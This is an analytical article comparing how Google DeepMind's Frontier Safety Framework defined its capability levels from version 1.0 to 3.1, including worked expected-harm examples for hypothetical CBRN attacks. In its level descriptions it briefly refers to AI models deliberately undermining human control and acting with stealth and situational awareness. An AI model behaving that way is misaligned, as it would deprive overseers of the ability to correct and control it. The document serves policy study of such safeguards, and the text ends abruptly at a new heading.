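# How Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels Changed from Version to Version

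## The framework, its versions and the full list of capability levels

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's set of protocols for finding dangerous capabilities in its most advanced AI models and deciding what protection those models need. The version that Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* has three parts. Google DeepMind identifies the capabilities that would let a model contribute to severe harm, tests its models periodically to see how close they are to having those capabilities, and applies a mitigation plan when a model comes close enough. Security mitigations protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse, limit what people can do with a model after its release.

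The framework covers only severe risks from a model's capabilities, and Google deals with other harms under its general AI Principles. Anthropic and OpenAI already had comparable documents in 2024. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, counts Google DeepMind as the third frontier AI company to adopt one. The review also says that Anthropic and OpenAI have since published separate documents to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, while Google DeepMind appears to rely on the one framework. If so, the wording of each capability level matters to regulators as well as to Google's own staff.

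### What a Critical Capability Level is

Google built the framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of capability at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because the definition applies to a model before Google adds safeguards, Google can still release a model that reaches a CCL if it judges the safeguards good enough. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no CCL counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

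Google describes deriving a CCL in two steps. Its researchers first identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a field. They then work out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to play a role in such a path, and that set becomes the CCL. For example, in version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google judged that many known biological threats were out of reach for non-experts, who did not know which agents could do great harm or how to acquire and misuse them. A model that supplied this knowledge would put these threats within their reach, so Google defined a CCL for that ability.

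Machine learning research and development (ML R&D), the work of building better AI systems, could lead to harm less directly. Dragan and colleagues thought a model good at this work might help other dangerous models spread, or might cause AI capabilities to escalate faster than anyone could manage. A model can reach an ML R&D level without any attack taking place. Since version 3.0, Google has called these capabilities a cross-cutting risk factor because they could contribute to several kinds of severe harm.

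The method leaves a lot to judgement. Google has to decide which paths are the main ones, how much harm counts as severe, and how much the model must contribute. It has also changed how it describes the method. Version 1.0 referred to paths to "harm", although the accompanying announcement referred to severe harm. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google referred to "foreseeable" paths to severe harm, and added that it had chosen its CCLs to be conservative and that their connection to real-world harm was unclear. Version 3.0 omits this caveat. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. This could be read as a move away from levels that err on the early side, though Google has not described it that way. The GovAI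 reviewer makes the more general criticism that Google could do more to justify its levels.

### Tests, thresholds and security levels

An early warning evaluation tests how close a model is to a critical capability level (CCL). An alert threshold is a result below a CCL that indicates the model may reach the CCL before Google next assesses it. Google adopted the term "alert threshold" in version 2.0; version 1.0 used a "pass" condition for the same purpose.

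Version 1.0 also specified the size of the safety margin. Google aimed to repeat its tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress and at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, quantity of data, algorithmic progress and computing power. It would design the tests so that a model passed them before coming within one of these intervals of a CCL. Version 2.0 contains no such figures, only an intention to evaluate the most powerful models regularly. Under version 3.1, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, with an exception for some low-risk releases, and again if a later version shows a material gain in capability. The glossary places alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than CCLs, but the framework no longer specifies how wide the margin should be.

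A security level is a grade of protection for model weights against theft. Version 1.0 used Google's own scale from 0 to 4, on which level 2 corresponded roughly to levels 3 to 4 of a draft scale by the research institute RAND. Since version 2.0, Google has aligned its levels with RAND's published scale, so "level 2" meant something different in 2025 than in 2024. In version 1.0, Google also postponed matching levels to individual CCLs. When announcing version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described its new recommendations as the minimum that the whole field of frontier AI should apply. Version 3.1 introduced the newest grade, Security Level 2+, which supplements RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

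For a model that has reached a CCL, Google adds a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk. A safety case is a written, assessable argument that Google's measures have reduced the risks tied to that CCL to an acceptable level.

Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which Google introduced in April 2026, sit below CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. A TCL marks a capability that Google considers risky in itself, and reaching one triggers its own assessment and mitigation process. Alert thresholds also sit below CCLs, but they only give notice that a CCL may be near. Google does not explain in practical terms where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, which the GovAI reviewer criticises in the case of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

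### Four versions in 23 months

**Version 1.0 (17 May 2024)** had four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. Google called the document exploratory and hoped to have it in force by early 2025. The document also listed possible additions, including misaligned AI, higher CCLs within the four domains, and the chemical, radiological and nuclear risks that Google's model evaluations already covered.

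**Version 2.0 (4 February 2025)** addressed the first two of those. Google widened the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, which it described as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. It also removed autonomy as a separate domain.

**Version 3.0 (22 September 2025)** added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Google also moved ML R&D from the misuse section into its own section, reasoning that models with ML R&D capabilities carry misalignment risks as well as misuse risks.

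**Version 3.1 (17 April 2026)** introduced TCLs and merged misalignment with ML R&D into one domain. Google announced this version only in a short note added to the September 2025 post. It said the new levels would help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

Successive versions are about seven to nine months apart. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google committed to updating the document at least once a year. Version 3.1 changed this to a review at least once a year, so Google could now meet the commitment without changing the document.

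No version later than 3.1 seems to have appeared. A copy of Google DeepMind's list of versions, taken on 29 July 2026, has 3.1 at the top, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that it was still the newest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, is consistent with this, since Google assessed that model against TCLs in two areas, CBRN and "Loss of Control", which correspond to the two places where version 3.1 has a TCL.

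### The levels by name

None of the four documents pairs every old level with a successor, so the pairings below are based on subject matter and the kind of actor or system each level describes. "Reworded" means Google changed the definition, whether or not it changed the name. "Moved" means Google put the level in a different part of the framework. "Downgraded" means Google gave the level a lower status. "Uplift", which appears in several level names, is the help a model gives a person towards a harmful act, measured against a stated baseline.

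| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, then CBRN | Bio amateur enablement level 1 (new) | CBRN uplift 1 (reworded) | CBRN uplift level 1 (reworded) | CBRN uplift level 1 (unchanged) |
| | Bio expert enablement level 1 (new) | Dropped | – | – |
| | – | – | – | CBRN uplift TCL (new) |
| Cyber | Cyber autonomy level 1 (new) | Cyber autonomy level 1 (reworded) | Dropped | – |
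| | Cyber enablement level 1 (new) | Cyber uplift level 1 (reworded) | Cyber uplift level 1 (reworded) | Cyber uplift level 1 (unchanged) |
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 (new) | Dropped | – | – |
| Deceptive alignment, then misalignment | – | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (new) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 (downgraded to illustrative) | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL (moved, downgraded, slightly reworded) |
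| | – | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (new) | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 (downgraded to illustrative) | Dropped |
| ML R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 (new) | Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1 (reworded) | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (reworded, moved) | ML R&D acceleration level 1 (unchanged) |
| | Machine Learning R&D level 2 (new) | Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1 (reworded) | ML R&D automation level 1 (reworded, moved) | ML R&D automation level 1 (unchanged) |
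| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Harmful manipulation level 1, exploratory (new) | Harmful manipulation level 1, exploratory (unchanged) |
| **Status of the seven entries** | Seven CCLs | Five misuse CCLs, two deceptive-alignment CCLs | Five CCLs, two illustrative CCLs | Five CCLs, two TCLs |

Each version has seven levels, but the dangers they cover have changed. Google dropped two levels and added two for different dangers in version 2.0, then did the same with one level in version 3.0 and one in version 3.1. In September 2025, for example, it dropped a level on automated cyberattacks and added one on manipulation. Four of the original seven levels have a successor in version 3.1, and Google has rewritten each of those four twice.

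The levels also differ in status. All seven levels in version 1.0 were CCLs of equal standing. In version 2.0, the five misuse CCLs each had a recommended security level, but the two instrumental reasoning levels, which concern models able to undermine human control, had none. By version 3.0, Google described those two as "illustrative only" and attached no criteria for accepting the risk. Google also did not count misalignment as a full domain. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains and, separately, an exploratory approach to misalignment.

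The move from an illustrative CCL to a TCL in April 2026 is harder to classify. The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL is a downgrade in tier, because it concerns significant harm where Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 concerned severe harm. But Google now attaches an assessment process and conditions for accepting the risk, which the illustrative level lacked. In practice the TCL may well bind Google more tightly than its predecessor did. The CBRN TCL is a plainer case, an extra level underneath an existing CCL. (The change log refers to CBRN TCLs in the plural, as Rijo points out, but Google defines only one.)

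A level's name does not reliably show whether its definition changed. Google rewrote the definitions of Cyber autonomy level 1 in version 2.0 and the CBRN uplift level in version 3.0, but kept both names. Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 has an entirely new name in version 3.1 but almost the same text. Google explains in a version 2.0 footnote that it removed the autonomy domain because the new misalignment section covers most of the advanced risk, but the document has no such note for the removed level on experts who develop novel biological threats.

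Every CCL in version 3.1 is a "level 1", so the numbers in the names don't show increasing danger either. In 2024 Google expected to add several CCLs at higher levels as AI advanced, but it has not yet done so for any kind of misuse. The old Machine Learning R&D level 2 is still in the framework under a name that ends in "level 1", and the only other level 2, for instrumental reasoning, is no longer in the framework.

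All the rewording of CCLs took place in versions 2.0 and 3.0. The definitions of the five CCLs in version 3.1 match those of September 2025 word for word, but for three of them (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), Google raised the recommended protection against theft from security level 2 to 2+. The footnote on misuse uplift still uses a baseline without generative AI, and it now also covers the new CBRN TCL.

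## How to tell whether a reworded level is triggered earlier or later

The change log that Google added in version 3.1 covers only that version's changes, so readers have to compare the old and new wording to work out how the definitions changed in February and September 2025.

A reworded level is triggered earlier if every model that would meet the old wording would also meet the new one, along with some less capable models. It is triggered later if only the more capable of the models that would meet the old wording would meet the new one. If each wording would be met by some models that would not meet the other, the direction is undetermined. This can easily happen because models can be strong in one area and weak in another. For example, a model can know a great deal of chemistry and still be poor at planning a project.

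A reworded level is triggered earlier if a less capable model would meet it, regardless of the date. Google could make a level harder to meet and a model could still reach it within months, if Google's models improve quickly enough.

### Splitting a definition into parts

Most definitions have up to six parts. The table shows the parts of CBRN uplift 1 as Google worded it in version 2.0.

| Part | What it specifies | CBRN uplift 1 in version 2.0 | Change that gives an earlier trigger |
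|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who receives the help | A "low-resourced actor" | Adding other kinds of actor |
| Task | What the model helps with | "Dual-use scientific protocols" | Adding other tasks, or easier ones |
| Size of help | How much difference the model must make | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase in ability" | Asking for less help |
| Baseline | What the comparison is with | No generative AI | Comparing with weaker tools |
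| Harm | What the help must lead to | A "mass casualty event" | Accepting a lesser harm |
| Possible or actual | Whether the effect must already have happened | Possible ("can be used to") | Accepting a possible effect in place of an actual one |

A reader can compare two versions of a level by putting the new wording of one part into the old definition, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether a weaker model would now qualify or a stronger one would be needed. The reader then restores the old wording and repeats the check for each other part that changed. The level is triggered earlier if every change lets a weaker model qualify, and later if every change requires a stronger one. If the changes have opposite effects, the result is "undetermined". This would happen, for example, if Google included better-funded attackers but also required more deaths, because the wording gives no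 way to weigh a wider group of attackers against a higher death toll.

Not every definition has all six parts. A level becomes harder to meet when Google adds a condition and easier when Google removes one. The size of help and the baseline may also have to change together, because "ten times cheaper" means little unless the reader knows what it is cheaper than.

The last part in the table is simple to apply. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower ML R&D level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to a stated degree. In version 3.0, Google kept only "has been used". Taken alone, that change means the level is triggered later, because a model that could be used this way but has not been no longer qualifies. The instrumental reasoning levels have the weakest condition, since a model reaches them if Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

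Changes to the baseline are also fairly easy to judge. A model looks more helpful when compared with a search engine and a textbook than when compared with earlier chatbots. Replacing a baseline of 2024 AI tools with one that excludes generative AI therefore triggers the level earlier, if nothing else changes.

Changes to the actor in a level's definition are harder to judge. Adding a group makes the level trigger earlier, but the effect of swapping one group for another may be unclear. Google wrote its first biosecurity level around a "non-expert" in version 1.0 and a "low-resourced actor" in version 2.0. A trained biologist with no money fits only the second description, and a rich novice fits only the first, so the change of actor alone doesn't determine whether the level is triggered earlier or later.

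Vague wording can also leave the result undetermined. If Google replaces "significantly" with "sufficient", a reader may be unable to tell which word sets the higher threshold. Test results from real models could help settle a conflict between two clear conditions, but only an explanation from Google would help with vague wording.

### Two readings of "additional expected harm at severe scale"

All three misuse CCLs in versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale". It covers most of what earlier definitions said separately about how much a model helps, the baseline and the harm. Whether a reworded misuse level is triggered earlier or later can therefore depend on how one reads this phrase.

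Expected harm is harm weighted by its probability. Google gives no formula, but in the simplest case the calculation is:

**Added expected harm = attempts × change in the probability of success × harm per success**

Suppose ten groups a year each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The added expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. With only one attempt a year, it is 10 deaths a year.

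The formula assumes that the model changes only the chance of success. A model might also attract new attackers or make a successful attack worse. In that case, the added expected harm is the total expected harm with the model minus the total without it, each calculated from its own number of attempts, chance of success and harm per success.

On the **total reading**, the added expected harm must itself be severe. If 50 deaths a year counted as severe (an illustrative figure), the model would meet the level in the ten-attempt case but not in the one-attempt case.

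On the **event reading**, "severe" describes the attack, and any added chance of such an attack is enough. The model meets the level in both cases, because an attack that kills 1,000 people is severe and the model has made it more likely. It would still meet the level if it raised the chance of success by only a hundredth of a percentage point. For rare disasters, the level is therefore triggered much earlier on the event reading than on the total reading.

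The order is reversed for frequent, smaller harms. If a model raises the chance of success by five percentage points across a million attempted cyberattacks, and each success causes $30,000 in harm, the added expected harm is $1.5 billion, although no single attack comes close to being severe. This model could meet a level on the total reading but not on the event reading. This difference matters more for cyberattacks and manipulation than for CBRN weapons.

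The two readings also need different evidence. A laboratory test can give some idea of how much a model improves a person's chance of success, but it cannot show how many people will try. On the total reading, two assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the CCL if they assumed different numbers of attackers. Better defences could also take a model back below the level without any change to the model, which is awkward for a capability level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, for example, describes capability thresholds as points at which "specific AI capabilities" would pose severe risk. Google's misuse levels since version 3.0 mostly specify an outcome, so its staff must infer the capabilities from their threat models.

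### Which reading Google seems to intend

Both readings are grammatical. "Expected harm" is a standard term for a probability-weighted total, which favours the total reading. The use of the phrase for manipulation also favours it, because a model might do great damage by slightly shifting many people's behaviour, without any one severe event.

Other passages support the event reading. In version 3.0, Google considers deployment safeguards adequate if they have reduced "the increase in likelihood of severe harm" to an acceptable level. Here "severe" describes the harm itself, and the model affects only its likelihood. In its October 2026 summary of its tests on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google explains that the CBRN level indicates a potential for "informational uplift with severe harm potential". In the new CBRN TCL, Google also applies the grade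 of harm to the attacks themselves.

But Google probably does not mean that any added chance, however small, is enough. If it did, almost any model that explains science well might qualify. Google says that a model below every CCL should lack the capabilities to "substantially contribute" to severe risk scenarios, which implies that a small contribution does not count. (In its May 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind had required only that a model be able to "play a role" in causing such harm to reach a CCL.) When it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios with "meaningful uplift". GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes both the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL as covering a "material risk" of attacks, although Google uses those words only for the TCL.

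The most plausible meaning is therefore that the model must make a severe event more likely by some material amount, which is the event reading with a minimum added. Google has not stated that minimum. A misuse level from version 3.0 may be triggered earlier than its predecessor if the minimum is low, or later if it is high. It is safest to compare each level on both readings and treat the direction of the change as settled only where they agree.

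### What counts as severe

None of the four versions defines "severe", and in the glossary of version 3.1 Google only ranks it above "significant".

Google used to give examples of severe harm, but the misuse definitions in version 3.0 have none. In version 1.0, its example of a severe cyberattack was one that disrupts critical national infrastructure. In version 2.0, Google referred to a "mass casualty event" in the CBRN definition and listed examples of high-impact cyberattacks in a footnote, including the disruption of key systems at well-defended organisations. These examples have no numbers, but they show what sort of event Google had in mind.

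California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is more exact. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. This definition has the same structure as the event reading with a minimum, because it sets a minimum harm for a single incident and requires the risk of that incident to be material. The law gives figures for the harm, but whether a risk is "material" is still a matter of judgement.

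Google has not adopted these figures. Version 3.1 only links to Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework, in a footnote on the sources that informed Google's own. Where Google draws the line for "severe" could affect whether a model reaches any level. Suppose Google reserved "severe" for cyberattacks that cost $10 billion or more. A $2 billion attack would then be well above the California figure but only "significant" in Google's terms. Version 3.1 has no TCL for cyber, so a model that made such attacks more likely, but not worse, might reach no level on the event reading. A CBRN attack in the same range would fall under the new TCL. There is no such gap if Google's line is at or below the California figures.

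### Comparisons that mislead

The number of levels doesn't show how capable a model must be to reach one. In version 2.0, Google went from two biosecurity levels to one CBRN level, but that level also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A lower figure can describe the same trigger point if it measures something broader. For ML R&D, Google's example in version 1.0 was a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, and in version 2.0 it was a twofold speed-up in AI progress as a whole. If algorithms accounted for half of all progress, tripling their pace while everything else stayed the same would double the total, so both figures would describe the same acceleration. Google also introduced each figure with "e.g.", so neither was a strict limit.

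Readers of reports on individual models can also mistake an alert threshold for a CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks changes in companies' published terms, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the CCL. A headline that the model had "reached Google's cyber threshold" would blur the two. Google can also move an alert threshold without changing the definition of the CCL. Under version 3.1, it may update the alert threshold if a model passes it but is still far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable. A later alert is therefore not evidence that the CCL is triggered later.

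Finally, Google can drop a level and still cover the risk elsewhere, so the lack of an autonomy domain in version 2.0 doesn't mean that Google stopped worrying about self-replicating agents. Google points to the misalignment section for "most of the advanced risk", and says in its footnote on the removal that the misuse side would need no heightened deployment safeguards and that security level 2 would be adequate. By Google's account, then, it moved one part of the risk and decided that the other needed no level of its own. Since "most" is not all, that account still needs to be checked by asking whether a model that met the old level would also meet one of the remaining levels.

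### Google's reasons, and the view from outside

In version 1.0, Google listed "greater precision in risk modeling" first among its aims for later versions and said it would refine its set of CCLs. When version 3.0 came out, Flynn and colleagues presented the "sharpened" definitions as part of a framework that addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

Google sharpened the definitions in the sense that they focus more directly on severe harm, but they have become less exact as measures. Every misuse CCL in version 3.0 has an explicit harm condition, whereas the two cyber levels in version 2.0 depended largely on how much a model cut the cost of an attack. The version 2.0 definitions included two rough figures, the twofold speed-up in AI progress and a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more" for cyberattacks, but no CCL in version 3.0 or 3.1 contains a number.

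Google's account implies that most of the levels reworded in version 3.0 should be triggered later, if the conservative levels of version 2.0 erred on the early side and Google then narrowed them to the most critical threats. A level that is now triggered earlier would be evidence against that account. Google also removed the note about conservatism, but this is weak evidence by itself because the deletion changed no definition. In version 3.0, Google still calls for conservatism in its evaluations because outsiders may work harder to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities than Google does in its tests, so some of the caution may have moved from the levels to the tests.

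Outside critics have commented more on vagueness than on strictness. The GovAI reviewer thinks version 3.1 is a meaningful improvement and recommends that other companies consider something like TCLs. But the reviewer calls the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important TCL to get right.

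Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, found the table of CCLs and TCLs in the Gemini 4 Argon report "very sloppy and confusing". He is more concerned that AI companies increasingly run a range of tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this can work in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely where the people in charge only want to appear safe. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him, but he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Google accepts part of this, and says in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The misuse levels give no figure for severe harm or for the added risk, so what each level means depends a good deal on Google's judgement.

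## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Every version of the framework has a level for models that could help people build biological weapons, and Google has worded it three ways. The table breaks the definitions into parts. It omits the version 1.0 level for experts, which has no equivalent in later versions.

| Part | Bio amateur enablement level 1 (1.0) | CBRN uplift 1 (2.0) | CBRN uplift level 1 (3.0 and 3.1) | CBRN uplift TCL (3.1) |
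|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological | CBRN | CBRN | CBRN |
| Actor | "Non-expert" | "Low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Same as the CCL |
| Task | Developing "known biothreats" | "Dual-use scientific protocols" | "Reference scenarios" | Same as the CCL |
| Size of help | "Significantly enabling" | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase in ability" | "Uplift" | "Uplift" |
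| Baseline | "Other means" | No generative AI | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Harm | "Severe harm" | "Mass casualty event" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Material risk" of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" |

### Amateurs and experts in version 1.0

Google's two biosecurity levels from May 2024 covered different dangers. The amateur level was for models that would give more people abilities that some already had. Google's examples were suggesting a plausible attack strategy and giving detailed instructions for developing a biological agent.

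A model reached Bio expert enablement level 1 if it significantly enabled a person with a PhD or more to develop "novel biothreats that could result in an incident of high severity". Google reasoned that very few biological agents could cause harm of exceptional magnitude, so enhancing one of them or discovering another just as harmful would make a very severe attack or accident more likely.

A model could have reached either level first. It would reach only the amateur level if it explained published methods step by step but produced no original ideas, and only the expert level if it proposed good experiments in terms that only a trained biologist could follow.

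### The wider domain in version 2.0

Version 1.0 had no level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, so version 2.0 gives an earlier trigger for them. Google was already testing its models for these capabilities in 2024. But under version 1.0, a model that gave excellent help with a nerve agent would not have reached any biosecurity level, and nothing in that part of the framework would have obliged Google to act.

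For biological weapons, it is unclear whether the changes mean the level would be reached earlier or later. Two of them point to later. A "mass casualty event" is narrower than "severe harm", since a disease released among cattle could ruin a country's farmers without killing anyone. The model must also provide more help than before, because it must both "significantly assist" the actor and produce a "substantial increase" in what the actor can do. Google's example of a possible cause of a mass casualty event was a self-replicating agent, which suggests that Google was thinking more of epidemics than of poisonings.

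The new baseline has the opposite effect, because "other means" in version 1.0 could have included older chatbots. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, warns of a "shifting goalpost". If the comparison improves every year, each new model can look like a small step while the absolute danger grows. Google avoids most of the problem by leaving generative AI out of the comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with it by fixing their baselines at 2023 and 2021, respectively. Google's baseline has no year, so better search engines or online courses could still make a model look less helpful over time.

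The change of task is harder to judge. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures used in both legitimate research and weapons work, and the overlap is large. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information needed for a bioweapon is also the information needed for an antidote or a vaccine. So a model could meet this part of the definition even if it had no information about weapons. But a model that is good at planning an attack and poor at laboratory work fits the examples in version 1.0 better than the wording of version 2.0.

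### Medium-resourced actors and reference scenarios

Only one change in version 3.0 clearly affects how soon a model reaches the level. Google widened the wording to "low to medium resourced actors", which includes better-equipped groups, so a model can reach the level sooner. A model could now qualify if it helps a small group with its own laboratory, even if it is no use to an amateur working in a garage.

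Google does not define "medium", but it hints at the meaning when it explains why it recommends security level 2. It judges these actors unlikely to threaten its model weights at the level of "OC3 groups", one of RAND's classes of attacker. State weapons programmes have far greater means, so they are presumably not included.

"Reference scenarios" can cover more than laboratory protocols. A scenario can run from the choice of an agent to its release, so help with buying materials or planning the attack could now count. But Google does not list the scenarios in the framework, and help with an attack outside them would not count, however much the model gave. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its threat modelling as a search for scenarios in which that model could plausibly give meaningful uplift. If Google revises the scenarios for each model, it can change what triggers the level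 without changing the wording.

Google also removed "significantly" and "substantial", so how much help a model must give to reach the level now depends on the phrase about expected harm. The two readings of that phrase can give opposite results for rare catastrophes, so it is unclear whether the level became broader or narrower overall. Still, the wider group of actors fits poorly with reading version 3.0 as a narrowing to the most critical threats.

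### The Tracked Capability Level

In April 2026 Google kept the wording of the CCL and added a TCL below it. The domain now has an earlier trigger, because a model can require assessment and mitigation for attacks too small to count as severe.

The two levels have the same actors, scenarios and baseline, so an assessor has to choose between them mainly by the size of the harm, and Google does not say how large the harm must be for either. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI review, rightly objects that the levels are too similar, but it overstates this slightly by saying they differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Only the TCL requires a "material risk", which makes it the clearer of the two.

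In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on three commuter rail lines in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several people who work on biological risks mentioned the attack to The Irish Times, and the worry is that AI tools could make similar attacks easier for such groups. Version 1.0 had no level for chemical weapons such as sarin. Under version 2.0 the attack would probably have counted as a mass casualty event, because casualties include the injured. Under version 3.1 the harm might count as severe, which points to the CCL, or only as significant, which points to the TCL. California's threshold, which Google has not adopted, would probably place the attack in the higher category.

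Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon separately against the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL in October 2026, so its staff must have some working distinction between the two. Adding two or three example attacks for each level to the framework would answer much of the criticism.

### What remains of the expert level

Google gave no reason in version 2.0 for dropping the expert level, and the lists of changes in later versions do not explain it either.

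Part of the old level's coverage remains. A biologist with a PhD who works alone on a small budget still counts as "low-resourced" in version 2.0. "Medium resourced" adds the same biologist with a few colleagues and a modest laboratory. On this reading, version 3.0 restores much of the old level, as long as at least one reference scenario involves experts.

The later definitions still omit experts with plentiful resources, such as those in a state weapons programme. An employee of a well-equipped government laboratory may or may not count as "medium resourced", depending on whether the assessor considers the employee's own resources or the laboratory's. The later definitions also no longer mention novel agents. Google may have a reference scenario involving one, but the definitions don't require it.

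Other companies mostly kept a threshold of this sort. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus in May 2025 only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. It listed six companies' thresholds, and four of the six companies had thresholds beyond that common one:

- OpenAI's "Critical" threshold included enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.
- Microsoft had three tiers, and help to experts appeared in all of them. The lowest was some assistance to an expert with a known threat.
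- Anthropic's second CBRN threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams.
- Meta also noted the importance of help to highly skilled actors.

Amazon and Google had only the common threshold, which put Google at the industry's minimum and behind most of the companies on the list.

There is a reasonable case for what Google did. OpenAI and Anthropic put help to experts or states at a higher level than help to novices, which implies that they expected to need the novice threshold first. The safeguards Google adds at the novice threshold would also hinder malicious experts. And nobody can easily test whether a model helps create a pathogen that has never existed.

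The case is weaker for protection against theft. Google justifies its recommended security level partly by saying that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. That holds for amateurs and small groups. But a model that could speed up a state programme would interest a government, and governments can afford much better hackers. Because there is no CBRN level above the current one, a model could become useful to such a programme without its CBRN capabilities triggering a higher recommended security level.

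Access controls raise a similar difficulty. The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all vet users who want advanced capabilities. Vetting should keep out most amateurs, but a qualified biologist at a respected institution would probably pass.

### An invented attack

Suppose that ten small groups a year try to release a known pathogen. None of them has trained biologists or much money, so they fit the description of the actor in every version. Each group has a 0.1% chance of success without generative AI and a 0.2% chance with a certain model. A successful attack kills 10,000 people. The added expected harm is:

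**10 attempts × 0.001 × 10,000 deaths = 100 deaths a year**

On average, such an attack would happen once in 50 years where it used to happen once in 100.

| Wording | Does the model reach the level? |
|---|---|
| Amateur level, 1.0 | Yes if doubling the chance is "significant", no if a gain of 0.1 percentage points is too small |
| Expert level, 1.0 | No, because there are no experts and no novel agent |
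| CBRN uplift 1, 2.0 | Same question as for the amateur level, but with two conditions on the size of the help |
| CBRN uplift level 1, 3.0 and 3.1, if "severe" describes the attack | Yes, unless Google's unstated minimum is above one extra attack per century |
| CBRN uplift level 1, 3.0 and 3.1, if "severe" describes the yearly total | Yes if 100 deaths a year is severe |
| CBRN uplift TCL, 3.1 | Probably not on a literal reading, because the attack itself is too harmful |

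In versions 1.0 and 2.0, the answer depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the difference in success rates. The model has doubled each group's chance of success, but only from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Google does not say which measure it uses. The number of groups doesn't matter, because both definitions concern what one actor can do.

From version 3.0 onwards, the number of groups that would try to use CBRN weapons can matter a great deal, but assessors know little about it. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools, in part to design explosive devices. The finding shows that violent groups use these models, but conventional explosives are not CBRN weapons, and the finding does not indicate how many people would try to use a pathogen.

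The last row of the table shows a gap between the TCL and the CCL. If Google decided that 100 expected deaths a year fell short of severe, the model would not reach the CCL. It would not reach the TCL either, because the TCL covers attacks with "significant but not severe harm" and an attack that kills 10,000 people is surely severe. In practice, a model that helps with a large attack would usually help with a smaller one too, and so could reach the TCL. Google's glossary also defines TCLs more loosely, by the level of harm at risk. Still, deleting "but not severe" from the definition would close the gap.

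Suppose ten groups a year attempt a chemical attack, a model raises their chance of success from 5% to 30%, and each success kills 30 people. The added expected harm is 10 × 0.25 × 30, or 75 deaths a year, not far below the figure for the pathogen. Version 1.0 had no level for chemical attacks. The model reaches the TCL if 30 deaths is a significant harm, but it reaches the CCL only if Google regards 30 deaths in one attack, or 75 a year, as severe.

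### A laboratory trial with novices

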